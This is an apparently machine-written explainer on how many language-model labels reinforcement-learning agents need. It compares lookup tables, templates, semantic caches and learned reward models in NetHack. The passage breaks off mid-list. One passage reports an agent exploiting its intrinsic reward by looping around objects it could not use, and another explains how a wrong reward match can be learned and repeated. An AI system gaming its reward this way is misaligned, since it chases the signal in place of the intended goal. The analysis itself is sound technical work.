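# Learned reward models and lookup tables: how many AI-generated labels reinforcement learning needs

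## Why an agent needs more rewards than a language model can label

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Traditionally, a person wrote the reward as a formula or watched the agent and scored it by hand. More recently, researchers have used language models to do the scoring. The model reads a short description of the agent's latest experience and judges whether it is good or bad, and the training program turns that judgement into a number. Each judgement is called a label, or annotation, and labels that a model produces to train another system are called AI feedback.

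An agent learning a complicated game may take billions of steps, while a language model running on one processor produces perhaps a dozen labels a second, so each label has to be used more than once. A lookup table stores labelled descriptions and returns a label when exactly the same description recurs. A learned reward model is a neural network trained on the stored labels to predict a label for any description, including new ones. The number of labels the language model has to produce depends a good deal on which of these the system uses and on how varied the agent's experience is.

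### Rewards that come too rarely

At each time step $t$ of training, the agent receives an observation $o_t$, which usually shows only part of the world, and chooses an action. The world changes, and the agent receives a new observation and a reward. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected sum $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. An episode is one complete run, for example from the start of a game to the character's death.

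A reward is sparse if it rarely differs from zero. For example, a reward of 1 for finishing the task and 0 for everything else is easy to write down and faithful to the goal, but it is nearly useless to an untrained agent. An agent that never reaches the goal by chance gets zero whatever it does, so the training algorithm has no direction in which to move the policy.

The usual remedy is an intrinsic reward, an extra signal that guides the agent while the task's own reward is still out of reach. The agent then trains on the combination

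$$\bar{r}(o_t) = r(o_t) + \beta \cdot r_{\text{int}}(o_t),$$

where $r$ is the task's reward, $r_{\text{int}}$ the intrinsic one, and $\beta$ a weight that the researcher picks. Someone still has to say what $r_{\text{int}}$ is. An expert can write it by hand, which takes knowledge of the task and has to be done again for the next one. It can measure novelty, so that the agent seeks out whatever it has not seen before, though this works poorly in worlds too large to explore exhaustively. A language model can write program code that computes it, provided that the state of the world is available in a form that code can read. Or a language model can judge the agent's experiences directly, one label at a time. This last option asks the least of the programmer and the most of the language model.

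### Tasks small enough to label directly

Two early systems show that direct labelling works when the task is small. *Reward Design with Language Models* (Kwon, Xie and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-3 to reward agents for playing in a style that a user had described. In its longest task, a negotiation over books, hats and balls that could last 100 time steps, GPT-3 judged each negotiation once, at the end. The agents trained once on each of 250 negotiating situations, which required roughly 250 judgements if every situation produced one negotiation. They came within about 4% of the accuracy of agents trained on the true reward.

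Their other tasks were single-step games, and for these they did not query GPT-3 during training. For the Ultimatum Game, in which a player accepts or rejects a proposed split of some money, they collected GPT-3's answers on 50 proposals in one batch before training. To reduce the number of queries, they saved these answers in what amounts to a very small lookup table and used them as the reward over 10,000 training steps, an average of 200 steps per proposal.

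Chu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning of Robotic Manipulations via Feedback from Large Language Models*, came closer to labelling everything. Their agent controlled a simulated robot arm, and Vicuna, a 13-billion-parameter language model, rated the arm's movements as good (+1) or bad (−1), with 0 for any answer the program could not read. This rating was added to the task's own sparse reward. With the ratings, the trained arm pushed the correct buttons in 70.3% of trials, compared with 41.6% without them, and took an umbrella out of its stand in 68.7%, compared with 26.1%.

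In their experiments, Chu and colleagues had this system query the language model at every fourth step because the queries were slow, though later work sometimes describes it as querying at every step. Training ran for at most 200,000 steps, so the model made at most 50,000 evaluations, each of which took two prompts. That many queries is manageable, but it would not be if training ran ten thousand times longer.

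### NetHack and its captions

NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987 drawn in text characters, is such a case. The player descends through more than 50 levels to find an amulet and then has to get out with it. Küttler, Nardelli and colleagues (2020) turned the game into a testbed for reinforcement learning in *The NetHack Learning Environment*. They chose it partly because it is very hard and partly because it runs fast, which mattered because the learning methods of the day needed millions or even billions of samples. The game has over 450 kinds of item and 580 kinds of monster. Experts usually take tens of thousands of turns to win, and an average successful run can easily last hundreds of thousands.

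The game also generates its levels at random, so a player almost never meets exactly the same situation twice. Novelty rewards work poorly here because nearly every situation is new, so novelty barely distinguishes one from another. A table that stored whole situations would work just as poorly, because hardly any entry would be used again.

Some of the tasks that Küttler and colleagues defined have very sparse rewards. In the Oracle task, the agent has to find a character who lives several levels down. Their agents trained for a billion steps and found her in only one episode, by luck.

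NetHack is convenient for a language model because the game prints a message at the top of the screen when something happens, such as "You kill the newt!", "The door opens." or "You find a hidden passage." The message can serve as a caption, a short text attached to the observation, and the language model judges the caption without seeing the map or the character's health. *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023), which describes a reward model trained on a language model's comparisons of these messages, reports that a message appears on about 10% to 20% of game screens, so the caption is empty on the rest.

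A caption omits nearly everything about the situation, which makes its label easier to reuse. The sentence "You kill the newt!" will recur constantly, even though the room in which the agent kills a newt will never recur in quite the same form.

### Labelling while the agent plays

*Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (Zheng, Henaff and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct comparison of lookup tables with learned reward models. Its system, ONI, produces labels during training from the agent's own experience, so it doesn't need a collection of recorded games to start from. The version in the *Reinforcement Learning Journal* (2025) gives the same speed figures for ONI.

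The agent and the language model run on separate machines. The first machine runs 480 copies of NetHack at once, and a learning program collects data from them and updates the policy. When a game produces a caption that has no label yet, the learning program adds it to a queue. A separate process takes each caption from the queue, inserts it into a prompt and sends the prompt to the second machine, where the language model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, runs on a single A100 data-centre GPU. The second machine sends back the label, which the system stores in a table next to its caption. The system then either reads the reward directly from the table or uses the table to train a reward model.

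Zheng and colleagues chose not to make the agent wait for its labels. The agent keeps playing with whatever labels exist at that moment, and the language model labels as many captions as it can in the meantime. This keeps training fast. The games ran at about 32,000 steps a second with no language model attached, about 30,000 with labelling switched on, and about 26,000 when the system also trained a reward model.

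The language model cannot label every caption, so the order of the queue matters. ONI's queue is last-in-first-out, so the newest caption is labelled first. If captions arrive faster than the model can label them, some older ones may never get a label. Zheng and colleagues chose this order for its simplicity and suggest trying a cleverer selection, such as favouring captions for which the reward model's predictions are uncertain. An advantage of labelling the newest captions first is that the labels keep up with the agent's behaviour as it learns.

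For the table and one kind of reward model, the language model answers yes or no to whether a message is helpful for making progress in the game. In the prompt's examples, killing a goblin and gaining a level is helpful, and so is picking up five gold pieces. "That door is closed." is neutral, and neutral messages count as unhelpful. Before answering, the language model has to write down what it knows about NetHack and then analyze the message in one sentence. Generating this text for every label takes time.

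### How far the labels go

A full training run took 2 billion steps over 19 to 20 hours, during which the language model labelled about 810,000 captions. It averaged about 11.5 labels a second, while the agent took some 30,000 steps a second. The model therefore produced one label for roughly every 2,500 steps, or 0.04% of them. Zheng and colleagues put the share at 0.02% or less on an older processor, the V100.

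At the same speed, labelling all 2 billion steps would take about five and a half years. The table below gives calculations for some less demanding schemes, based on Zheng and colleagues' figures and Klissarov and colleagues' figure for the share of screens that carry a message. The calculations assume that each processor labels at a constant speed and that total speed rises in proportion to the number of processors.

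| What gets a label | Labels | Time on one A100 | A100s needed to finish in 19.5 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | 2 billion | 5.5 years | about 2,500 |
| Every fourth step | 500 million | 1.4 years | about 600 |
| Every step with a message, if 20% have one | 400 million | 1.1 years | about 500 |
| Every step with a message, if 10% have one | 200 million | 200 days | about 250 |
| What ONI labelled | 810,000 | 19.5 hours | 1 |

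The agent trained on a single A100 with 48 CPU cores. Labelling every step as it happened would have required thousands more machines. Querying the language model at every fourth step was enough for the robot arm, but here it would still take well over a year.

Labelling could run faster than 11.5 a second with a different model, better equipment or a prompt that asked for less writing. But a language model a hundred times faster would still need about 20 days to label every step of a run that the agent finishes in less than a day.

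Leaving out the screens without a message saves many labels and does the agent little harm, because an empty caption gives the language model nothing to judge, and one label can cover all of the empty captions. Even so, if every message in the game were different, 810,000 labels would cover only 0.2% to 0.4% of the 200 to 400 million messages, and it is hard to see how the agent could learn anything from so few labels.

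### Captions that repeat

Zheng and colleagues point out that many of the encouraging messages, such as those for killing a monster or finding a hidden passage, recur throughout the early part of the game, where their agents spend their time. ONI also never sends a labelled caption back to the language model. The figure of 0.04% counts only the labels produced, so the share of steps for which a label is available can be far higher. A few thousand labels could cover most of what a beginner sees if they are on very common messages, but labels on rare messages would add almost no coverage.

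Rewarding a message every time it appears is risky if the agent can produce that message on demand, because it can then collect the reward forever. Repeated rewards for "You kill the newt!" would be fairly harmless, since the supply of newts is limited. Klissarov and colleagues ran into the problem with their own intrinsic reward. Their language model rated messages about armour and weapons highly, which was reasonable because a good player picks such things up and uses them. But the agent's permitted actions did not include using them, and it fell into endless loops around objects it could do nothing with.

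The remedy in both Motif and ONI is an episodic count correction. The system counts how often each caption has appeared in the current episode and divides the intrinsic reward by the cube of that count:

$$r_{\text{normalised}}(o_t) = \frac{r_{\text{int}}(o_t)}{N(c_t)^3},$$

where $c_t$ is the caption at step $t$ and $N(c_t)$ is the number of times it has appeared so far in the episode. The first appearance earns the full reward, the second an eighth, the third a twenty-seventh and the tenth a thousandth. The terms shrink so quickly that their sum, $1 + 1/8 + 1/27 + \dots$, never exceeds about 1.2. However long the agent lingers, one caption can earn it only a fifth more in an episode than it earned the first time.

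Zheng and colleagues also tried a different intrinsic reward, which measured how closely the words of a caption resembled those of a stated goal. The agent did quite well when this reward included the count correction, but its success rate without the correction was zero on all three tasks they tried.

The correction needs no labels, only a count of captions, which takes little compute, and it works the same way whether the reward comes from a table or a reward model. It does change which labels are most useful. Within one episode, nearly all of the intrinsic reward comes from the first appearance of each helpful caption, so labeling a message that appears five hundred times is worth little more than labeling one that appears once. Across episodes, labeling the common message is still more useful, because the count resets with each new game and the same label then provides the full reward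 again.

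## Lookup tables: reusing a label only when the input matches

ONI-retrieval, the simplest version of ONI, stores the language model's answers in a hash table instead of training a reward model. Each entry pairs a caption with a label, which is 1 if the language model classified the caption as helpful and 0 if it did not. The table can find a caption by its exact text almost instantly, however many entries it holds.

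### From caption to reward

Suppose the agent searches a wall and the game prints "You find a hidden passage." The learning program looks for that exact sentence in the table. If the sentence is there, its label becomes the intrinsic reward. If it is not, the intrinsic reward is 0 and the caption joins the queue for the language model. Zheng and colleagues write the rule as

$$r_{\text{int}}(o_t) = \begin{cases} H(c_t) & \text{if } c_t \in H \\ 0 & \text{if } c_t \notin H \end{cases}$$

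where $H$ is the table and $H(c_t)$ is the label it holds for caption $c_t$. The program then applies the episodic count correction, multiplies the result by $\beta$ and adds it to the task's own reward.

The agent does not wait for labels, so a new caption earns no reward until its label arrives. Each of the 480 games advances by about 60 steps a second, so a five-second delay spans about 300 steps. The episodic count keeps rising in the meantime. If a caption has appeared three times in a game when its label arrives, its fourth appearance earns only 1/64 of the full reward, and it cannot earn the full reward until the next game.

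The table needs no training, so researchers don't have to choose a learning rate, network size or decision threshold. They can also look up an entry to see why the agent received a reward. The weight $\beta$ still needs tuning. Zheng and colleagues used 0.5 for the tasks with sparse rewards and 0.1 for maximising the game score, where a larger weight gave worse results.

The table stores the language model's answers exactly, including its mistakes. ONI queries the language model only once per caption, so a wrong answer stays in the table for the rest of the run. The labels are also coarse, so finding a few gold pieces and finding a rare artefact both earn 1.

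A missing label gives the agent no reward, which matters only when the caption is helpful, because an unhelpful caption would have been labeled 0 anyway. Gaps in an exact-match table can therefore withhold rewards the agent should have had, but they never add incorrect ones. This failure is fairly safe, though inconvenient for exploration. When the agent first does something useful, perhaps after a long and lucky game, it earns no reward and has to do it again after the label arrives to be credited.

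### How much a small table can cover

How much these gaps matter depends on the table's coverage. Let $p(c)$ be the share of the agent's messages that consist of caption $c$, leaving out the empty captions. The coverage of a table $H$ is the summed frequency of the captions in it:

$$C(H) = \sum_{c \in H} p(c).$$

A coverage of 0.8 means that four in five of the messages the agent sees have a label. Coverage depends on the agent as well as the table, because message frequencies change when the agent learns to reach new parts of the game.

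As an invented example, suppose an agent plays 100 games and sees 20,000 messages, which fall into three groups.

| Group | Distinct captions | Appearances of each | Share of all messages | Share of first appearances in a game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 10 | 1,200 (12 in every game) | 60% | 11% |
| Occasional | 100 | 50 (one in every second game) | 25% | 56% |
| Rare | 3,000 | 1 | 15% | 33% |

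Labeling only the 10 common captions gives 60% coverage. Labeling the 100 occasional ones as well raises coverage to 85%, with only 3.5% of the distinct captions labeled. The 3,000 rare captions make up the remaining 15%. Each adds 0.005 percentage points, so it takes 1,200 labels on rare captions to cover as many messages as one label on a common caption.

In this example, the labels on rare captions would be useless, because each of those captions appears once and its label arrives afterwards. Even if the language model labeled each caption before the next message appeared, the table would miss the first appearance of every caption, or 3,110 of the 20,000 messages. The table could therefore supply a label for at most 84% of messages.

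Because of the count correction, most of the intrinsic reward comes from a caption's first appearance in each game, so the last column of the table shows shares of first appearances. The share of messages overstates how much of the reward a small table would deliver. The 10 common captions account for 60% of the messages but only 11% of the first appearances. Adding the occasional captions raises the share of first appearances to 67%. If helpful messages are spread evenly over the groups, a table of 110 labels would therefore deliver about two thirds of the reward, mostly from captions that appear in about every second game.

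Zheng and colleagues found that the table worked better than they had expected. They trained agents on three tasks with sparse rewards: finding the Oracle, and reaching the staircases on the third and fourth levels. Agents with only the task's reward failed completely. Agents with ONI-retrieval learned all three tasks, and often did nearly as well as those with a trained reward model. Zheng and colleagues say the likely reason is that messages recur in the early game, which fits the example above, but they don't present this as a measurement of coverage.

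### Template keys

ONI's table has separate entries for "You kill the newt!" and "You kill the jackal!", so the language model has to judge both. A less strict table could replace the variable part of a message with a placeholder before looking it up, so that both become "You kill the {monster}!" and share one label. NetHack has hundreds of kinds of monster, so this single template could greatly reduce the number of labels needed. "{number} gold pieces." would likewise cover every amount. Zheng and colleagues use the {monster} form when they discuss these messages, but their table stores the full captions.

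A template also gives rewards sooner. If the language model has already judged killing a newt, the agent can earn the reward the first time it kills a jackal.

A template ignores whatever fills its blank, so killing a newt, about the weakest monster in the game, gets the same label as killing a dragon. This loses nothing if the labels are yes-or-no and both kills are helpful. A template such as "You see here {item}." would be a mistake, because the amulet that the player needs to win would share a label with a worthless rock. The label for both would depend on which item the agent found first.

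*Generative Caching for Structurally Similar Prompts and Responses* (Chakraborty, Nath and colleagues, 2025) tested templates with stored answers to requests rather than stored rewards. One experiment used 10,000 generated shopping requests of the form "I want to buy {item}, under the price range of {price}". The correct answer was the item and its price limit. An exact-match table never found a match because no request occurred twice. A cache that matched requests by similarity found a match for 91% of them, but every answer it returned was wrong because it named the item from an earlier request.

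Their own system, GenCache, groups similar requests and has a language model write a short program that picks out the variable parts and puts them into the answer. It found a match for 98% of the requests, and about 2% of those answers were wrong. When the wording varied as well, it matched 84% and got about 8% of those wrong. One pattern looked for an item after words such as "buy" or "need", so given "want a wireless headphone. need it in black", it returned "it in black".

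GenCache computes a new answer each time, so the answer can depend on the variable part of the input. A reward template that returns one stored label ignores the variable part, so someone has to decide for each template whether that part matters. In NetHack a person could probably do this by hand, because the game builds many of its messages by filling in blanks. Automating it can be wasteful. When Chakraborty and colleagues used GenCache with an agent that diagnoses faults in cloud services, GenCache made 536 language-model calls to create templates, and only 56 of them led to a usable program. Still, the share of the agent's queries that the system could answer from storage rose from 34% with exact matching alone to 55% with exact matching and GenCache together. For a shopping agent it rose from 6% to 37%.

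### Nearest-neighbour lookup

Templates only help when messages share a fixed pattern. A more general approach is to look for the stored caption whose text is most similar to the new one. An embedding model turns each caption into a vector, a list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings tend to get similar vectors. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. With $c^*$ as the most similar caption in the table, the reward becomes

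$$r_{\text{int}}(o_t) = \begin{cases} H(c^*) & \text{if } \text{sim}(c_t, c^*) \geq \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold that the researcher chooses. This is the same as setting a maximum distance of $1-\tau$. At $\tau = 1$, the rule is practically an exact match. Lowering $\tau$ lets each label cover more captions, including new wordings that no template would catch, but it also merges captions that differ in one important word.

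It also removes the safety of the exact-match table. A caption that resembles a helpful one without being helpful itself now earns a reward.

Companies that run chatbots use the same method, called semantic caching, to save money. If a new question is similar enough to an old one, the system returns the old answer instead of calling the language model. In a test of 500 prompts, *SemanticALLI* (2026) found no exact repeats, but a similarity threshold of 0.90 found a match for 39% of them. That figure includes any wrong matches.

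*Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent* (Cui, Ma and Tang, 2026) tested several caches on streams of chatbot prompts and web searches. It measured how much each cache reused answers and whether the wrong answers stayed within a set share of all queries. The table below compares three fixed thresholds with Surplus, the paper's own method, which estimates the risk of each match and adjusts how much risk it accepts as it runs.

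| Stream | Reuse at 0.97 | Reuse at 0.98 | Reuse at 0.99 | Reuse with Surplus, at most 1% of queries wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot prompts | 65.6% | 51.5% | 32.3% | 25.5% |
| Web searches | 23.2% | 17.0% | 8.6% | 6.9% |

All three fixed thresholds exceeded the 1% limit on both streams. In its worst run, the 0.97 threshold led to wrong answers for about 5% of all queries, and even 0.99 led to wrong answers for 2.6%. Staying within the limit meant giving up most of the reuse. About 30% of the web searches could not have correctly reused an answer at any threshold, because nobody asked the same thing again in any wording.

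Correct and incorrect matches often have the same similarity score. *Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures* (2026) describes so much overlap that any single threshold either lets in too many errors or loses much of the reuse. *TweakLLM* (2025) reports that, on a set of paired questions, about 10% of the matches were wrong at a threshold of 0.70. A stricter setup with a second model to check the matches reduced this to 3%, but it found only about a fifth of the valid ones.

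A better embedding model does not necessarily solve this. *Closing the Operational Gap in Semantic Caching* (2026) points out that a model can rank good matches above bad ones and still perform badly at a fixed threshold, where performance depends on the actual scores and not just their order.

One alternative is to give every stored entry its own threshold. A cache called vCache does this by estimating the probability that a match is correct from its similarity $s$. *MVR-cache* (2026) gives the formula as

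$$\Pr(\text{correct} \mid s) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\gamma(s - t)}},$$

where $t$ is the similarity at which a match is as likely to be right as wrong, and $\gamma$ controls how sharply the probability rises around that point. vCache fits both numbers separately for each entry, using cases in which it called the language model anyway and could compare the new answer with the stored one. A reward table could do the same, since each newly labelled caption shows whether its nearest neighbour had the right label. But this takes extra labels. In the tests by Cui and colleagues, vCache never reused an entry before it had four such comparisons, and between 33% and 64% of its decisions on three of the streams involved entries with fewer.

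Even when a cache meets its guaranteed error rate, that rate only measures how often its answers differ from the language model's. *Many Steps into One* (2026) tested a cache of this kind on tasks where the language model was usually wrong, and 62% to 92% of the reused answers were also wrong. Likewise, better matching in any reward table cannot make the labels more accurate than the model that produced them.

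These error rates may be too high for rewards. A chatbot's answer has to fit the question in detail, whereas a reward label is either 0 or 1, and two quite different messages can both deserve a 0. But an agent in training does more of whatever earns a reward, so if a wrong match gives a message a reward of 1, the agent may learn to produce that message more often. People who use a chatbot don't go looking for its mistakes, so an error rate measured on a fixed stream of questions would then be too low.

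In *Cache-Efficient Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with LLM-Derived Priors*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) had a language model suggest actions to a reinforcement learning agent and reused the suggestions in similar situations. On four text-based tasks, the cache supplied about 80% of the suggestions and reduced the number of queries by a factor of 3.8 to 4.7. The agents' success rates were within 2.5 percentage points of the best method compared. The cache adjusted its similarity threshold during training according to how well the agent did. In a separate test on recorded data, a cache with fixed settings needed 31% of the queries and scored 0.58, compared with 0.61 without a cache, while the adjustable one needed 26% and scored 0.62. These results are encouraging for nearest-neighbour lookup, but a poor suggestion is less dangerous than a wrong reward, because the agent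 also learns from the task's real reward which suggestions to ignore.

### Similarity to a goal instead of a label

Similarity can also replace the labels altogether. Zheng and colleagues compared ONI with ELLM-BoW, the word-similarity reward that failed without the count correction. ELLM-BoW simplifies ELLM, an earlier method in which a language model proposes goals and the agent earns a reward for captions close to them. ELLM-BoW instead compares each caption with one fixed goal, a short text written by the researcher, and uses no language model judgments.

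"BoW" stands for "bag of words". The method looks up a ready-made vector for each word in a text and adds the vectors together, which ignores the order of the words. The reward is the cosine similarity between the caption and the goal $g$, with the count correction applied:

$$r_{\text{int}}(o_t) = \frac{1}{N(c_t)^3} \cdot \frac{\text{embed}(c_t) \cdot \text{embed}(g)}{\lVert \text{embed}(c_t) \rVert \, \lVert \text{embed}(g) \rVert}.$$

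Zheng and colleagues chose this crude method because it is fast. They also tried Sentence Transformers, which embed a whole sentence at once and take more account of its meaning. On a V100, this slowed training from 28,000 steps a second to 1,400, even when the system could store and reuse the embeddings. Computing them afresh every time made training about 100 times slower than the crude method. A run of 2 billion steps that takes 20 hours at full speed would take over 16 days with stored embeddings and nearly three months without them.

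Nearest-neighbour lookup would face a similar problem, since it also needs embeddings. The delay hardly matters for a chatbot. In tests by Chakraborty and colleagues, embedding a request and finding the nearest group took about 0.05 seconds, compared with 3.5 seconds for a call to the language model. But an agent that takes 30,000 steps a second sees thousands of messages every second, and an exact-match table can look them all up with almost no delay.

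On the standard tasks, ELLM-BoW matched or came close to ONI and Motif. The usual goal text mentions killing monsters, collecting gold and going down the stairs, and many of the helpful messages contain related words. A rough measure of whether a message was on topic seems to have been enough for these tasks, without labels from a language model.

Zheng and colleagues then gave the agents two opposite goals, with no reward from the task itself. One goal was to kill monsters but not collect gold, and the other was to collect gold but not kill monsters. The ELLM-BoW agents collected about the same amount of gold and killed about the same number of monsters under both goals. This is expected when word vectors are added up, because both goal texts mention gold, combat, killing monsters and going down the dungeon. A phrase like "never prefer" adds a couple of words to the sum without reversing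 the meaning of the rest.

ONI's agents did behave differently under the two goals, concentrating on fighting under one and on gold under the other. This result almost certainly comes from ONI-retrieval, the version with a lookup table, although one panel of the paper's figure is labelled ONI-classification, the version with a trained reward model. The main text, the figure's main caption, the plot legend and the appendix with the prompts all refer to ONI-retrieval.

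The comparison somewhat favours ONI, because Zheng and colleagues also changed the worked examples in its prompt to suit each goal. In the prompt for the combat goal, killing a goblin was labelled helpful and picking up five gold pieces was labelled unhelpful. The prompt for the gold goal reversed these labels. ELLM-BoW received only the goal text. Even so, a method that only adds up words could not easily use such examples, whereas a language model can apply them to messages it has not seen before.

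The table only stored the language model's judgements, so it did not have to interpret either goal. But each judgement applies to only one goal. The label "helpful" for killing a newt, for example, becomes wrong when the goal changes from combat to gold. The language model therefore has to fill a new table for each goal, while ELLM-BoW only needs a new sentence.

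## Learned reward models: extending labels to similar inputs

A lookup table can only return labels that the language model has already produced. ONI-classification, the second version of ONI, gets the same yes-or-no labels from the same prompt but uses them to train a small neural network that predicts the label from a caption's text. The agent's reward comes from that prediction, so a caption can earn a reward before the language model has labeled it.

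### From caption to prediction

Zheng and colleagues use a convolutional network that takes in a message character by character and has no list of words. Small filters slide along the input and respond strongly wherever a certain pattern appears. A filter in the first layer might respond to a few neighbouring letters, such as "kil". The network has five convolutional layers, each with 64 filters, and the later layers combine short patterns into longer ones. After the first, second and last of these layers, a pooling step keeps the largest of every three neighbouring responses, so the exact position of a pattern matters less. Three ordinary layers and an output unit then reduce the result to one number.

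This number is the predicted probability that the language model would label the caption helpful. With $\phi$ standing for the network's trained parameters and $r_\phi(o_t)$ for the probability, the reward is

$$r_{\text{int}}(o_t) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } r_\phi(o_t) > \eta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\eta$ is a threshold. Zheng and colleagues set it to 0.5, so a caption earns 1 whenever "helpful" is the more likely label. The episodic count correction and the weight $\beta$ then apply as they do with the table.

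The table now only stores training examples. The network sets the reward even for captions that already have a label. Unlike in ONI-retrieval, a caption's reward can therefore differ from its stored label, and it can change during a run because the network keeps training.

### How a label on one kill can cover another

"You kill the newt!" and "You kill the jackal!" begin with the same 13 characters, counting spaces. If the network has learned that this opening usually goes with the label "helpful", it can predict the right label for the jackal message without a labeled example of it.

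The following numbers are an illustration, not a measurement. Suppose the network simply added up a contribution from each pattern it found and turned the sum $z$ into a probability with

$$P(\text{helpful}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

Suppose every caption starts at −1, "You kill the" adds 3, and "closed" subtracts 2. The jackal message then has a sum of 2, which gives a probability of 0.88, so it earns the reward. "That door is closed." has a sum of −3 and a probability of 0.05. A caption with no familiar pattern stays at −1, which gives 0.27 and no reward. The real network works on the same principle but combines patterns in more complicated ways.

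One label would not be enough to teach the network this. If its only example were "You kill the newt!", labeled "helpful", the network might score "You see here a newt corpse." just as highly, because one label doesn't show whether the killing or the newt made the message helpful. A few more labels would resolve the ambiguity, such as "helpful" for killing a gecko and a grid bug and "unhelpful" for "You miss the newt." Labels on further kills would then add very little. A lookup table, however, needs a separate label for every monster, and the hundredth label is as useful as the first if the agent meets both monsters equally often.

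Nearest-neighbour lookup measures similarity with a general-purpose embedding model, which may well place "You kill the newt!" close to "You miss the newt." because both are about fighting a newt. ONI's network learns from the labels which differences matter, but it has nothing else to learn from. NetHack uses "destroy" instead of "kill" for zombies and other undead monsters, so the network would learn little about "You destroy the gnome zombie!" from labels on messages about newts and jackals. An embedding model would probably treat the two verbs as similar.

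There is some indirect evidence that networks of this kind treat such messages alike. Motif's reward model also uses a character-level convolutional network, and Klissarov and colleagues' list of its highest-scoring messages includes those for killing a newt, a cave spider, a grid bug and a gecko. They took the messages from data held out of training, but messages this common were very likely in the training data too, so the network may have learned each one separately. Zheng and colleagues did find that ONI-classification performed slightly but consistently better than the table, which they attribute to its ability to handle unseen messages.

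Predicting labels also removes the delay, because the reward model can reward a new caption the first time it appears, when the count correction still allows the full reward. In the invented example of 100 games, a table could never reward the 3,000 rare captions in time, but a reward model could reward the helpful ones that follow a familiar pattern.

The same mechanism can reward a caption that doesn't deserve it, whereas an exact-match table does so only if the language model mislabeled that caption.

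### Training on the first few labels

At the start of a run, the network has very few labels to learn from. If it trained continuously on the first few hundred captions, it would train on the same examples thousands of times and overfit, memorising their accidental details. ONI therefore makes only a few updates to the network each time a new batch of labels arrives, until it has received 25,000 labels. After that, it updates the network continuously alongside the policy.

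ONI trains on 256 examples at a time, so 1,000 labels allow only four updates before the examples repeat, while 25,000 allow about 98. The language model produces an average of 11.5 labels a second, so it needs about 36 minutes to produce 25,000. By then the agent has taken about 57 million steps, or about 3% of the run. With a much slower language model, the restricted phase would last much longer.

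Zheng and colleagues had ONI label each caption only once so that the training data would contain as many different captions as possible, but this also affects what the network's probabilities mean. The usual loss for a yes-or-no classifier, which measures how far its predictions are from the labels, is

$$-\big[\,y \log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\,\big],$$

where $y$ is the label and $p$ the predicted probability. If the language model judged a doubtful caption ten times and called it helpful three times, the average loss would be lowest at $p = 0.3$, and the network would learn that the caption is doubtful. With only one label, the loss keeps falling as $p$ approaches 0 or 1, whichever the label happens to be.

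In practice, the outputs did move close to 0 or 1 as training went on, which Zheng and colleagues attribute to the single labels. They suspect that the threshold hardly matters because the outputs are so close to 0 or 1. Several values of $\eta$ gave similar results on their four tasks, and so did using the probability itself as the reward. A threshold of 0.5 was marginally better only when the agent trained without task reward. An appendix lists the threshold as 0.7 where the main text has 0.5, but given these results the discrepancy is unimportant.

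An output of 0.99 may only mean that the network has closely fitted a message's one label, rather than that the message is almost certainly helpful. This would make it harder for ONI to label the most uncertain captions first, as suggested, because when nearly all outputs are close to 0 or 1, they barely show where the network is uncertain. Zheng and colleagues tested the threshold $\eta$ with plenty of labels. With very few, more captions might get outputs in the middle of the range, and the threshold could matter more.

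### Learning scores from comparisons

Yes-or-no labels can't rank one helpful event above another, so ONI-ranking, the third version of ONI, uses the language model to compare two captions instead. Each label records which caption shows more progress towards the goal, or that neither is better.

Klissarov and colleagues, who first used this format, give two examples of answers from their language model, Llama 2 70B. In the first, the model chose a message about a staircase and an orcish helmet over "It's solid stone." The choice was sensible, but part of the reasoning was that the staircase might lead deeper into the dungeon, which is wrong because the staircase leads up. In the second, the model chose neither "It's solid stone." nor an empty message.

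The agent sees one caption at a time, so it needs a number for each caption and not a list of comparisons. The Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, provides one. It gives each observation $o$ a score $r_\phi(o)$ and assumes that the probability of preferring one observation to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P_\phi(o_1 \succ o_2) = \frac{e^{r_\phi(o_1)}}{e^{r_\phi(o_1)} + e^{r_\phi(o_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_\phi(o_1) - r_\phi(o_2))}}.$$

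Here $o_1 \succ o_2$ means that the language model ranks $o_1$ above $o_2$. The probability of this is 0.5 when the scores are equal, 0.73 when $o_1$ scores 1 higher, and 0.88 when it scores 2 higher.

A neural network computes the scores, and training adjusts it so that the language model's actual answers become probable. The loss for one pair is

$$L = -\big[\,w \log P_\phi(o_1 \succ o_2) + (1-w) \log P_\phi(o_2 \succ o_1)\,\big],$$

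where $w$ is 1 if the language model preferred the first caption, 0 if it preferred the second, and ½ if it preferred neither. Training minimises the average of this loss over all labelled pairs.

For example, suppose the network currently scores "You find a hidden passage." at 1.5 and "It's solid stone." at −0.5. The difference is 2, so the predicted probability that the language model prefers the passage is 0.88. The table below shows what happens for each answer the language model could give. The last column is the size of the gradient, which determines how strongly training changes the two scores.

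| Language model's answer | Loss | Effect on the scores | Strength of the push |
|---|---|---|---|
| The passage is better | 0.13 | Moves them slightly further apart | 0.12 |
| The stone is better | 2.13 | Moves them together and eventually reverses them | 0.88 |
| Neither is better | 1.13 | Moves them together until they are equal | 0.38 |

The less likely a label is under the network's current scores, the more it changes the network, so a label that only confirms those scores is almost wasted.

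Scores also imply comparisons that the language model never made. If the passage beats a closed door by 1 and the closed door beats solid stone by 1, the passage beats solid stone by 2. This extends each label further, provided the language model's preferences are consistent. If it preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores could reproduce all three answers, and the best fit would give all three captions the same score.

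### Motif: label first, train the agent afterwards

Motif needs a collection of recorded games to start from. To build one, Klissarov and colleagues trained ten agents for a billion steps each to maximise the game score. They recorded 100 games from each agent at every 100 million steps, so the collection contained both clumsy and more skilful play. It included about 10 million observations but not the agents' actions or rewards.

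Motif then works in three stages:

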